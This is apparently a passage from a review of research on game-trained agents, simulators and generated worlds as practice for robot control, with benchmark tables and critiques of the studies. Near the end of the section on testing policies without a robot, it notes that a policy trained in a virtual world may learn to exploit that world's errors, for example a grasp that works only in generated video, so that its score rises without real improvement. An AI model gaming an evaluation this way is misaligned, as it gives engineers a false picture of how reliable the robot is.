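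The model learned timing, among other things. In the platform game *Give Up*, the length of a key press largely determines how far the character jumps. A smaller version of the model made 12% progress before training and 92% afterwards. In this test, training raised the share of key presses for which it specified a length from 1% to 47%.

Training on other games can also improve an agent's performance in a familiar one. Game-TARS succeeded in 42% of Minecraft tasks before its developers added 200 billion tokens of data from other games, and in 65% afterwards. It also outscored novices in two of four unfamiliar browser games. These scores were its best from at least five attempts per game, and the games paused while it was thinking.

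Liu and colleagues looked at which skills transfer. They generated practice games for combat, for running and jumping, and for dodging, and trained seven copies of a small model on different combinations. They then tested the copies on three unfamiliar games, each of which depended mainly on one of these skills:

| Practice games | Shooting game | Obstacle course | Dodging game |
|---|---|---|---|
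| Combat | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Running and jumping | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Combat, running and jumping | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Running, jumping and dodging | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| All of these | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| None (random play) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Without practice at the relevant skill, an agent trained on other games did little better than random play. With that practice, its skills carried over to a game with different graphics and a different engine. Combining skills sometimes helped, but adding practice at running and jumping cut the dodging score from 0.74 to 0.43 because the agent kept moving forward and fell. Combat practice took up just as much of the training data without causing this drop, so the loss looks like negative transfer rather than the result of a smaller share of dodging data.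 A shared action model trained on games therefore needs practice at a wide range of skills, which more games of the same kind would not provide.

### Have general-purpose models overtaken game agents?

In games that wait for the player, they have. Jiang and colleagues gave the 50 held-out games to the newest general-purpose models, to agents trained on games and to 15 people who were playing them for the first time:

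| Player | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with game training | 31.2% | 15.0% |
| PLAYER-1, trained on 172 games | 19.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.3% | 5.2% |

The general-purpose models also lead in Minecraft, a familiar game. On a set of Minecraft tasks, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 83% for Gemini 4 Argon and 74% for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 65% for Game-TARS. The team's own game-trained agent reached 70%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. DeepMind's 2025 conclusion that general pretraining does not produce competent action in games no longer holds for models like these. As recently as April, *GameWorld* (2026) described game agents as far from human-level performance. By November, GPT-6.1 Terra made 69% progress on the paper's games, compared with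 83% for an expert player.

Game training is still useful. The game-trained agents in the table are far smaller than the leading general models, and game training more than doubled Qwen3.5-9B's progress. On GameWorld, it lifted this small model above GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. On the five OmniGameArena games, Liu and colleagues' agent with 4 billion parameters scored 0.64 and the best general-purpose model scored 0.47, but they compared it only with models from before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. The large models may also have seen some of the games during training. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of open-source games, warns that a model's training data may have included public games and their code.

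The larger reservation is that the game in Jiang and colleagues' test stopped while a model chose an action, whereas people played in real time. Aggarwal and Welleck's *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) measures the effect of this difference with 100 short games, each in one version that requires real-time play and one that does not. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, solved 9% of the real-time versions and 66% of the others. The models could make up part of the difference by writing a program to watch the screen and play for them.

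### What new games do not test

All of these agents used a keyboard and mouse or a gamepad. A new game changes what the buttons do, but the set of buttons stays the same, so success in 50 new games is very little evidence of how well an agent would control a new body.

Games are also made for people to learn, and many display their controls on the screen, whereas a robot trying to open a stuck kitchen drawer has no such instructions. In The Gunk, an adventure game it had not trained on, SIMA 2 worked out how to use a suction tool because the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" appeared on the screen.

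The timing that Jiang and colleagues' model learned would not be enough to open a drawer. In a platform game, holding a key for a third of a second produces much the same jump every time. A robot that pulls a drawer for a third of a second may open it fully, barely move it or lose its grip, depending on the drawer's weight and friction.

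## Experiments that carry game training over to robots

Some researchers train one network on games and robot data at once, and others train it on games first and then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. In both cases, the evidence that game training helps comes from comparing the network with the same network trained without games.

### Training on games and robots together

Gato, DeepMind's 2022 network, was the best-known early attempt and learned about 600 tasks by behaviour cloning. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) cites its scores as 87% on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and 31% on Atari, where 0% is random play and 100% is human level. One set of weights could evidently hold both kinds of skill, but these scores don't show whether training on games improved or worsened the network's control of the arm.

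Durante and colleagues pretrained a 277-million-parameter model on 13.4 million video frames. Slightly more than half came from Minecraft and Bleeding Edge, a multiplayer combat game, and the rest from two simulated robot arms. They fine-tuned the model on each arm's data separately and compared it with a version without the pretraining. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which an arm carries out a series of instructions such as opening a drawer, pretraining raised success at the first instruction from 20.6% to 64.8%. On Language-Table, where the arm pushes blocks around, success rose from 40% to 42%, a difference that could be due to chance even with 750 attempts.

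The large gain on CALVIN is weak evidence that training on games helps robots, because the pretraining data included the CALVIN recordings. The pretrained model had trained on them 100 times before fine-tuning began. To isolate the effect of the games, the researchers would have needed another model pretrained on the robot data alone.

The hospital test avoids this problem because the pretraining contained no hospital data. The model had to judge from video how agitated or sedated an intensive-care patient was. Pretraining on games and robots raised its accuracy from 70.3% to 95.7%. But a simpler combination of the same pretrained image and text models reached 92.6% with no game or robot data, so the gain over that alternative was only 3.1 percentage points.

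Szot and colleagues, at Apple and Georgia Tech, ran a more informative experiment. Their Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) starts from a pretrained image-and-text model, which Gato did not. Its 2.2 million recordings consist of:

- 1.2 million from 22 kinds of robot in the Open X-Embodiment collection
- about 606,000 from Atari and Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with varying levels
- about 400,000 from simulated robots, household planning, a grid-world puzzle called BabyAI and phone apps

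GEA writes discrete actions, such as button presses, as words. It encodes each of a robot's continuous commands as two tokens, one from each of two learned lists of 512. The first token gives a rough version of the command, and the second corrects the remaining error. The team trained the agent first with behaviour cloning, then with reinforcement learning in three simulated settings, including Procgen.

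The finished agent succeeded in 94.7% of attempts on Meta-World and scored 32.7% on Atari, both slightly better than Gato. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on the tasks it covered. A simulated mobile robot, for example, picked up the requested object in 82.5% of attempts, up from 60.5%. But the Atari score fell from 40.3% to 32.7% during this stage, even though the agent was still training on Atari recordings. So reinforcement learning on some tasks can make the same network worse at others, including other games.

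To measure the effect of mixing domains, Szot and colleagues trained a smaller version on about a third of the data from six of the sources. They compared it with models trained on one source each. Separately, they trained the mixed version three more times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied:

| Test | Trained on this source only | Trained on all six | Average of three more runs on all six |
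|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN robot arm | 35.5 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| Mobile robot picking up objects | 54.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 |
| Procgen games | 23.7 | 24.5 | 27.2 |
| Phone apps | 48.9 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| BabyAI puzzle | 82.1 | 84.7 | 81.7 |

The repeat runs support a benefit from mixing for CALVIN and Procgen, but they show almost no difference for phone apps and BabyAI and suggest a loss for the mobile robot. The team concludes that mixing helps everywhere, which is how it looks in the first comparison.

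Performance on CALVIN also improved greatly in some tests without Meta-World, the other robot arm in the mixture. In these tests, the team trained models on pairs of sources drawn from CALVIN, the mobile robot, phone apps, BabyAI and Procgen. Performance on the mobile robot and on BabyAI got worse with several of their partners. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on a single source repeated their recordings more often and may have memorised them. Mixing in almost any other data can reduce memorisation, which would help CALVIN without teaching the model anything about robot arms.

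### Games first, then a robot arm

*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of a robot policy with and without game training. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month, nearly as many hours as in the DROID robot dataset. The team used 259 of these hours for training. An inverse dynamics model then inferred the key presses and mouse movements in another 1,055 hours of YouTube video.

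These inferred labels contain many errors. The inverse model's keyboard accuracy ranged from 61% to 86% in six games from its training data. In games outside that data, it was 48% for a shooting game and 28% for a two-dimensional game. A key press counted as correct only if it fell in the right twentieth of a second.

The team trained InternVL3-1B, an image-and-text model with about a billion parameters, to predict the players' inputs, and then fine-tuned it on robot demonstrations. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on the same demonstrations without any games:

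| Test | No games | 259 hours of recorded play | Recorded play plus 1,055 hours with inferred inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, long tasks | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| LIBERO, other three sets | 95.0% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| LIBERO, average of all four sets | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World, simulated arm | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm, cube into a box | 70% | 80% | 80% |

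The paper's main result is a 96.6% success rate on LIBERO. Game training accounts for about 12 percentage points of that, and about ten of those 12 come from the long tasks, where it makes a difference of 39 points. With 500 attempts per set, luck during testing cannot explain a difference that large.

But the score of 54.2% without game training is suspiciously low. Most of LIBERO's long tasks join two short ones, such as turning on a stove and then putting a pot on it. A policy that succeeds at each part 95% of the time should complete about 90% of such tasks. The model without game training probably scored lower because it had not finished learning. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned for 15,000 steps, a tenth as many as the recipe they followed used. The training error of the model without game training hardly moved for the first 1,000 steps or so, while the game-trained model's error fell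 immediately.

Game training may therefore give a model a head start that longer fine-tuning would erase. It could still save time and perhaps demonstrations, though the researchers didn't vary their number. Fine-tuning both models for the full 150,000 steps would show whether the gap lasts.

Each score also comes from a single training run. In repeat runs by Szot and colleagues, the same model's success rate at picking up objects ranged from 46.5% to 53%, so differences of a few points between single runs mean little. The 39-point gap is much stronger evidence, but one unlucky run could still explain part of it.

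Game recordings contain both video and the player's inputs, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the result. Choi and colleagues think the inputs matter because they teach the model how observations relate to actions. A third model trained on the same gameplay video without the inputs would test this.

The real-robot result is weak evidence that game training helps. The SO101, a small robot arm, had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. Each policy trained on 208 demonstrations and then made 30 attempts. The game-trained policies each succeeded 24 times and the other policy 21 times, a difference that could easily be chance. On Meta-World, the averages count four difficulty levels equally. The game-trained models did better on the hardest tasks, succeeding 20% and 24% of the time compared with 8% for the other model, but slightly worse on the easiest ones.

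### Navigation and the eight-minute robot dog

Navigation skills learned in games should carry over to robots. A walking robot whose low-level controller accepts a speed and a turning rate has much the same controls as a game character, and both have to find a route using images from a moving camera.

In the CANVAS test, a simulated robot followed instructions, some of them misleading, through places such as an office and an orchard. The 259 hours of recorded play brought no improvement, but adding the YouTube video raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. Most of this gain came from misleading instructions in two places. Success on these rose from 53% to 87% in the orchard and from 40% to 73% on a pavement. These percentages are consistent with 15 attempts per condition, in which case successes would have risen from 8 to 13 in the orchard and from 6 to 11 on the pavement.

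The same YouTube video lowered the scores on LIBERO. Choi and colleagues explain that handling objects requires precise examples, while navigation depends more on planning and benefits from a large and varied collection. This is plausible because the inferred inputs contain errors, and a key press at slightly the wrong moment still shows which way the player was going but is a poor example of accurate movement. However, each model was trained only once, and the team says the difference needs further study.

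According to Silicon Canals, the company General Intuition trained a model entirely on video-game data and then fine-tuned it on eight minutes of real-world robot data. The model steered a four-legged robot around an office using only a front camera, while people walked past and new objects appeared. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* adds that the eight minutes of data came from the street, so the office was a new kind of setting. The robot explored freely and occasionally clipped a chair leg or a bin. On a nearby screen, the same model was playing a game like Fortnite.

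This is the most direct demonstration here of one model acting in both a game and the physical world. Neither outlet describes a comparison with a model that had no game training. The result is also hard to score because the robot had no destination to reach. Eight minutes of data is far too little to learn to walk from, so a low-level controller presumably moved the legs while the model chose where to go.

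Someone could measure what the games contributed by fine-tuning an ordinary image-and-text model on the same eight minutes of data and counting both robots' collisions over several hours. A small network trained only on those eight minutes would be a useful addition, since avoiding furniture may not require much prior knowledge. A second test could give the robots a destination several rooms away to show whether the games had taught the model to search as well as avoid obstacles.

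Outsiders may soon find such tests easier to run, because General Intuition is starting to make its models available, as Takahashi (2026) reports in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*. The company had already raised $320 million in June, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026). The funding shows that investors believe in the approach, but it is not evidence that game training helps robots.

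### PhysCode, a shared action format tested only in games

A shared action format might let a model apply more of what it learns in games elsewhere. The same key can tilt the camera in one game and move the character in another, so a network trained on raw key presses gets conflicting examples. *IPR-1* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the keys with PhysCode, a set of learned codes that describe what an action does.

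PhysCode works much like IGOR's latent actions, but its codes help predict features of the later frame instead of the frame itself. The network that chooses the codes also receives a short description of the action and, for part of the training, a map of how each point in the image moved. This is designed to give actions with similar physical effects, such as jumps in two games, the same code even if the games look different.

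The full system, called IPR, combines these codes with a world model. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose image-and-text model, proposes several sequences of codes. The world model predicts the outcome of each, and software translates the best sequence into the game's controls. Reinforcement learning on the predicted outcomes then improves the proposals.

Zhang and colleagues collected about four minutes of human play from each of 1,000 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1, their system raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score for achieving a game's goals from 0.18 to 0.49 across 200 games. In a separate test on 50 games kept out of training, it performed better as the number of training games increased.

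The improvement in these scores probably came more from the world model and the reinforcement learning than from the codes themselves. When the team trained world models on all but ten games and tested them on those ten, using PhysCode instead of raw key presses lowered the squared prediction error from 0.0430 to 0.0403 but raised the average absolute error from 0.1153 to 0.1212.

The PhysCode paper includes no robot tests and leaves real-world use to future work. As with IGOR, a robot would need its own way to translate the codes into motor commands, and the codes would probably not capture force.

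### Recognising objects and handling them

The evidence suggests that most of a robot's ability to find the right object in an image comes from pretraining on ordinary images and text, rather than from games. When Szot and colleagues removed all such pretraining and kept the game and robot data, success on CALVIN fell from 48% to zero. It was 13% with only the vision part pretrained and zero with only the language part pretrained. Pretraining had a much larger effect than mixing domains.

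Game training may add a further benefit. One of LIBERO's four sets keeps the scene the same and changes only the goal, so the policy has to work out which object the instruction refers to and what to do with it. Training on the 259 hours of recorded play reduced failures on this set from 32 to 7 in 500 attempts. When the model also trained on the YouTube video, it failed 31 times, which erased almost all of the improvement. The LIBERO policies received only the current camera images, so better memory cannot explain any of their gains. These experiments did not test whether games teach a robot to remember where it has already searched.

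No experiment here shows that games teach a robot to control force or make fine contact. GEA trained on 1,000 demonstrations each of inserting a peg and plugging in a charger in the ManiSkill simulator, and failed at both in all 100 attempts. It stacked one cube on another in only 4% of attempts. These failures can't be attributed to the games in its training data, because there was no version trained without them. Szot and colleagues attribute the low scores to a camera view that often hid objects, and in Meta-World the same model inserted a peg every time.

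Nothing in a keyboard recording could fill this gap directly, which is consistent with Brooks's objection about touch. The policies in *D2E* and GEA also had no touch sensors, so they couldn't have used such knowledge to correct a slipping grasp. The real arm in *D2E* only had to move a cube into a box, and almost any grip firm enough to hold the cube would work.

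## Practice in simulators and generated worlds

Researchers can build practice worlds that, unlike commercial games, contain the robot's body and the objects it will handle. They can run many copies of such a world in parallel, and no hardware breaks when the robot fails. But the robot must later work in a real place that differs from the one where it practised.

### Two ways to build a practice world

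Dong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of virtual world. A physics simulator, such as MuJoCo, keeps an explicit record of every object's shape, position, velocity, mass and friction, and advances in short time steps. At each step it calculates which surfaces touch and what force F acts on each object. It then changes each object's velocity from v to v + (F/m)Δt, where m is the object's mass and Δt is the length of the step. Finally, it moves the objects and draws what the robot's camera would see.

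A world model, such as the one Dreamer 4 uses for Minecraft, relies on patterns in the recordings it learned from rather than an explicit record of objects and their properties. When a gripper pushes a cup, the cup moves because cups moved in similar recordings, so the network doesn't have to represent the cup's weight.

A simulator's errors come largely from the numbers people put into it. According to Dong and colleagues, builders routinely match an object's shape to photos or scans but mostly assume its physical properties. A photo can't show how a cloth stretches, for example. Small layout errors also matter. In clinic rooms rebuilt from photographs, moving a device slightly can affect whether a robot arm reaches the device's screen. Simulated images also differ from camera images, and closing that gap can take experts months.

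World models look more realistic because they learn from real video, but they can simulate only what their recordings cover. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, shows an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles a different one. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes world models showing failed grasps as successes, an error that does more harm in training.

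### Domain randomisation

If nobody knows the friction of the real cup, an engineer can train the policy on many different values. This method, called domain randomisation, works as follows:

1. Choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass, friction, lighting or camera position.
2. Draw a random value from each range and set up the simulated scene with those values.
3. Let the policy attempt the task, and reward it if it succeeds.
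4. Update the policy, draw new values and repeat.

Suppose a gripper lifts a cup between two fingers. Each finger presses with force N, and friction holds the cup if 2μN is at least mg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m is the cup's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². If the simulated cup always weighs 200 grams and μ is always 0.5, a force of 2.0 newtons per finger is enough, and a policy rewarded for a gentle grip will settle near that value. If the real cup weighs 250 grams and μ is 0.4, each finger must press with 3.1 newtons, so a robot using that policy will drop the cup.

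If the mass now varies evenly between 100 and 300 grams and μ between 0.3 and 0.7, a grip of 2 newtons drops the cup in about 48% of scenes, so training pushes the policy towards a firmer grip. A force of 4.9 newtons holds even the heaviest and most slippery cup in the range. It also holds the real cup, whose mass and friction nobody measured, because both lie within these ranges.

The firmer grip would crush a paper cup that collapses at 4 newtons. A policy with a memory of recent observations can do better by starting gently and squeezing harder if the cup slips. Randomisation favours this strategy because the right force changes from scene to scene. But the method can fail if the real friction coefficient lies outside the randomised range. With μ = 0.2, the same cup would need 6.1 newtons. It can also fail if the simulator leaves out something important, such as the bending of the cup's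 wall.

The choice of randomisation ranges affects results on real robots. DexSim2Real, by Dong and colleagues, adjusts its randomisation using an image-and-text model's scores for how realistic the simulation is. Policies trained with random scores instead succeeded less often on real robots.

As early as 2018, Julian, Heiden and colleagues trained basic skills in simulation and combined them on a real Sawyer arm with little or no practice on the arm itself (*Scaling simulation-to-real transfer by learning composable robot skills*). More recently, Dong and colleagues report that a system called DexAgent rebuilt simulated scenes from a single video, and that policies trained in those scenes carried over to real two-armed tasks.

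*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that when appearance is randomised, much of the training can go to irrelevant variation in lighting and texture. A large pretrained model can already recognise a cup in most lighting, so the paper favours using simulated practice to teach the model how to do the task.

### Training a policy in a generated world

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared practice in simulators with practice in generated worlds in *World-Gymnast*, testing the resulting policies on a real WidowX arm. They started with a VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations. Given one image and an instruction, the VLA acted for up to 40 steps while a world model generated what the camera would show. GPT-4o judged from the video whether the attempt had succeeded.

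The policy makes eight attempts at each task. Each attempt scores 1 or 0, and training makes the actions in that attempt more or less likely according to (score − mean)/standard deviation. If two attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success counts +1.6 and each failure −0.5. If all eight fail, the scores are identical and the policy learns nothing from them. This was a problem in the physics simulator, where the starting policy rarely finished a task, so the researchers rewarded partial progress instead.

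They then gave each policy 50 attempts per task on the real arm:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus practice in a physics simulator | Plus practice in a generated world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the aubergine in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the aubergine in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Practice in the generated world raised the average from 28.5% to 67.5%, while practice in the simulator raised it to 45%. The simulator-trained policy scored lower on three of the four tasks, even though it had the advantage of practising in copies of the test scenes. But the two policies were trained with different rewards, so the result doesn't show that the world model's physics was better.

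Reinforcement learning was essential to the gain. When Sharma and colleagues instead trained the policy to copy its successful attempts from the generated world, average success on the real arm barely changed, ending at about 29%.

The accuracy of the world model also matters. In *GroundedDream* (2026), practice in a generated world raised a two-armed robot's average success on four real tasks, including grasping a pen and inserting a test tube, by 20 percentage points. Practice in an earlier version of the model, before the researchers corrected its physics, raised it by 8 points. The world model needed only 80 recordings from the real robot.

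### Genie 3 and Qwen-RobotWorld

Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, generates a place from a written description or an image and lets a user or an agent explore it in real time with a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2, an agent trained in games, practised in these generated places. In generated cities, it attempted tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. As in ASKA, a Gemini model scored each attempt and the agent learned from them.

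*SIMA 2* reports higher scores on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. The agent also improved on most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in generated natural landscapes where it had not practised. This is evidence that practice in one kind of scenery can help in another. However, Gemini again supplied both the rewards and the final scores, and Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds. Most of the tasks required only navigation, and none used a robot.

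Qwen-RobotWorld covers many more bodies, with more than 20 types in its training clips. Its video generator has 20 billion parameters and was trained on 8.6 million clips, 70% of them from manipulation, driving and indoor navigation. The model takes actions as sentences, such as "grasp the red cup and lift it vertically", so the same instruction can produce video of a single arm, a humanoid or a robot hand.

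*Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) gives these benchmark results:

| Benchmark | Qwen-RobotWorld | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| EWMBench, mainly robot motion | 4.60 | 4.05 |
| DreamGen Bench, robot videos | 4.952 | 4.758 |
| WorldModelBench, physics and instructions | 8.99 | 9.27 |
| PBench, physical behaviour and image quality | 0.804 | 0.827 |

The model came first on the two robot benchmarks and behind some closed models on the broader ones. All four benchmarks rate videos, and EWMBench has only 21 test cases. A high score means that the video looks right and follows the instruction, but it doesn't show that the video could teach a policy to grasp. The sentences also leave out most of the detail needed to control a motor. A policy that outputs joint angles would need them translated into words before it could practise in this world, and the words would not distinguish a grasp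 that just holds from one that just misses.

### Testing a policy without the robot

Generated worlds can also replace some real trials when engineers want to compare policies. The policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, the world model generates the result, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model then scores the video. The comparison is useful only if these scores agree with those on the real robot.

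*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* compared predictions from a generated world with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar conditions, it tested eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction for a two-armed robot. The generated world ranked the policies accurately but gave them lower success rates than they achieved in reality. For one policy, it also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most, a new background less, and extra toys on the table least. Each trial lasted eight seconds, so the test covered only short tasks.

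Most such studies report a correlation between success rates in the generated world and in the real one, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 540 trials, but its world model replayed the policies' action sequences, so the policies did not react to the generated images. In *ProWorld* (2026), where the policies did react, the correlation was 0.95, and in *PlayWorld* (2026) it was 0.88.

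Success rates in a generated world can be wrong even when they correlate highly with those on a robot. If three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time on a robot but 10%, 25% and 40% in a generated world, the correlation is exactly 1. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, therefore describes such tests as most useful for ranking policies. An engineer could use them to choose which policy to try on the robot, but not to decide whether it is reliable enough for a customer.

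The scores can also be too low or too high. Google DeepMind's were too low, while both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy. In the *DreamTrue* experiments, earlier models turned failed grasps into successes, so they tended to score a policy with a true success rate of 10% at about 18%. Those true rates were measured in a physics simulator rather than on a robot.

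Speeding up a world model can make even its ranking of policies wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares five world models that generate images by removing noise in steps. With only two steps, some of them reversed the real order of two policies.

These checks mostly involve policies that did not train in the virtual world used to test them. A policy that did train there may have learned to exploit that world's errors, for example by using a grasp that works only in generated video. Its score would then rise even if it performed no better on the robot, so engineers need real trials, or at least a different virtual world, to test it fairly.

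### Skill2Real

He and colleagues moved written skills from simulation to a real arm, instead of a trained network. A general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, practised on 90 simulated tasks by writing short programs that called a fixed set of operations for observing the scene and moving the arm. It played three roles:

- The Proposer wrote and ran the programs, using only information that a real robot could also obtain.
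- The Verifier could inspect the simulator's hidden record of objects. It explained each failure in terms of what the Proposer could observe.
- The Governor admitted a new skill to the library only if further simulated trials supported it.

Each skill in the library combines written advice with a code template. The model first learned local skills, such as picking up an object, and then task-level skills, which combine local skills into longer programs with ways to recover from mistakes.

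After 2,700 practice attempts, He and colleagues froze the library and gave it to GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a real UR5e arm. The simulated arm had been a Franka Panda, so the skills had to work for a different model and a different body. The four real tasks were placing an object in a container, sorting objects, arranging numbered cubes to complete a sum, and putting an object in a drawer and closing it. Each version of the system had 20 attempts per task:

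| Skills available to GPT-6 Astra | Placing | Sorting | Sum | Drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% | 35% | 0% | 27.50% |
| Task-level only | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 37.50% |
| Local only | 80% | 80% | 65% | 0% | 56.25% |
| Both | 95% | 85% | 85% | 50% | 78.75% |

The robot succeeded in 63 of 80 attempts with the full skill library and in 22 without skills, a difference far too large to be chance. The model and the robot interface stayed the same throughout, so the skills caused the improvement. The smaller gain from task-level skills alone could be due to chance. Local skills contributed most, but the robot completed the drawer task only when it had both kinds.

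The real-robot test lacks a useful control, a skill library that the model writes from general knowledge without practice. Results in simulation suggest that practice and feedback matter. On unfamiliar long tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 2% of the time without skills, 39% with a library from training without the Verifier, and 56% with the full library. All the real-robot trials also used the same library, so they don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

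The robot received no demonstrations or further training for the tasks, but engineers supplied the calibrated cameras and low-level control. The programs were weaker in tight spaces. In simulation, a rival system that uses a VLA for its movements did better at putting a bowl in a drawer, which He and colleagues attribute to its quicker reactions. Skill2Real is good evidence that knowledge about how to do a task can pass from simulation to reality, but it doesn't show that simulated practice can teach delicate motor control.

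*ASPIRE* (2026) also gives evidence of transfer, though less direct. Skills discovered in simulation raised success at lifting a can from 65% to 95% on a different, real robot, but a coding agent still had to adapt its programs through trial and error on that robot.

Sometimes the simulator's description of the robot may be enough without practice. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), experience from simulation cut the average time to press a real button from 740 seconds to 371. Access to the simulator's files, which describe how the robot's parts and joints connect, cut it to 348. Each condition had only three trials, but the result is a reason to test whether a robot needs the practice or just the information.

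### The EVA proposal

In November 2026, Dong and colleagues proposed a longer path from virtual practice to real work, called Embodied Virtual-to-Real Agents (EVA). It starts from a general-purpose model that can already operate software and complete a few physical tasks:

1. The agent practises in virtual worlds and keeps the changes that improve it. The worlds become more varied and more realistic, and the cycle repeats.
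2. The agent enters the real world without earlier experience there, and performs stably enough to act freely.
3. Its real experience makes the virtual worlds more accurate, and it continues to improve in both.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 already provide the starting point, though they complete physical tasks unreliably. Researchers have also demonstrated parts of the first step. Agents can build simulated rooms, invent tasks and learn from their attempts, as SIMA 2 did in Genie 3. The generated tasks still need checking. In RoboGen, an early system of this kind, 19 of 155 tasks failed because of errors in the scene or the reward. No one has yet taken a single agent through a long series of increasingly realistic worlds and into the real one.

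Skill2Real is a small version of the second step, limited to one arm and four tabletop tasks. Short loops between real and virtual practice are examples of the third. In *RoboBridge* (2026), skills from simulation continued to develop over ten episodes on a real robot. Recova, another system that Dong and colleagues describe, rebuilt real workstations in simulation and practised recovering from failures there, which raised average success on four real workstations from 77.5% to 87.5%. It is still unknown whether such loops can continue for long without people repairing the robot, the simulator or the success checks.

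Dong and colleagues expect virtual worlds to match reality as a by-product of randomising enough scenes, appearances and physical values. The cup example gives a reason to doubt this. Randomising over wider ranges helps with quantities the simulator represents, but it can't add the bending of a cup's wall to a simulator that treats every object as rigid, so a person or an agent has to notice that the bending is missing.

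One proposal is to judge an agent ready for the real world when its overall results in virtual and real trials agree. This test may be too weak, because in the ManiGuard benchmark, simulated success rates followed the real ones but simulated violation rates did not. An agent could therefore cause more damage than expected while succeeding as often as predicted.

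## Tests of general-purpose models as robot controllers

In Skill2Real, GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm with skills that another model had practised in simulation. Other researchers have tested how well a general-purpose model controls a robot without such skills, when it has to choose every movement itself.

### One turn of the control loop

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for testing a general-purpose model as a robot controller. The model's weights must stay fixed, and there must be no trained robot policy between the model and the robot. Fixed software may still convert a gripper target into joint angles, since this is only geometry. The team applied these conditions to RoboDojo, a July 2026 benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

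In one task, the robot has to pick up a named object, such as a pair of scissors, from among several. Each turn works as follows:

1. The model receives the instruction, images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the position of each gripper and the angles of the joints. It receives no distances or object coordinates, so it has to estimate them from the images.
2. The model chooses a target. It can set any of 14 numbers, seven for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. To lift the scissors, it might change only the height of the right gripper, to 0.89 metres.
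3. The software checks the target and plans a path to it. If the arm can't get there, the model receives an error message and the robot stays still. Otherwise the software sends the joints 25 commands a second until the movement is finished.
4. The model receives new images and the remaining error, for example that the gripper stopped 20 millimetres from its target. It then chooses again.

An attempt succeeds if the robot lifts the scissors at least 10 centimetres. It fails if the model gives up, uses all 100 turns or runs out of simulated time.

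Researchers call this a zero-shot test because the model gets no training or examples for the tasks. The term describes only the evaluation, and Dong and colleagues caution that the models may have trained on robot data beforehand. GPT-6 Astra came out two months after RoboDojo, which limits how much material about this benchmark it could have trained on, but it may have trained on plenty of other material about robot arms.

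### LIBERO in July, RoboDojo in September

In July 2026, general-purpose models could barely control robots. Berman and colleagues tested them with a simulated arm on 40 tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. The simulator paused while a model decided what to do. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the highest.

The models made more progress on parts of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks because it made fewer mistakes. Models can therefore rank differently on partial progress and on finished tasks.

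In September, Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged a 22.48% success rate over 2,100 attempts on RoboDojo. It scored higher than all 40 robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, scored 19.34%. The well-known π0.5 scored 6.91%, and its successor, π0.7, was not on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same tools, and DeepSeek-Flash scored 1.92% in a shorter test of 420 attempts. The software around the model cannot explain a gap that large, so the result is mostly due to GPT-6 Astra itself.

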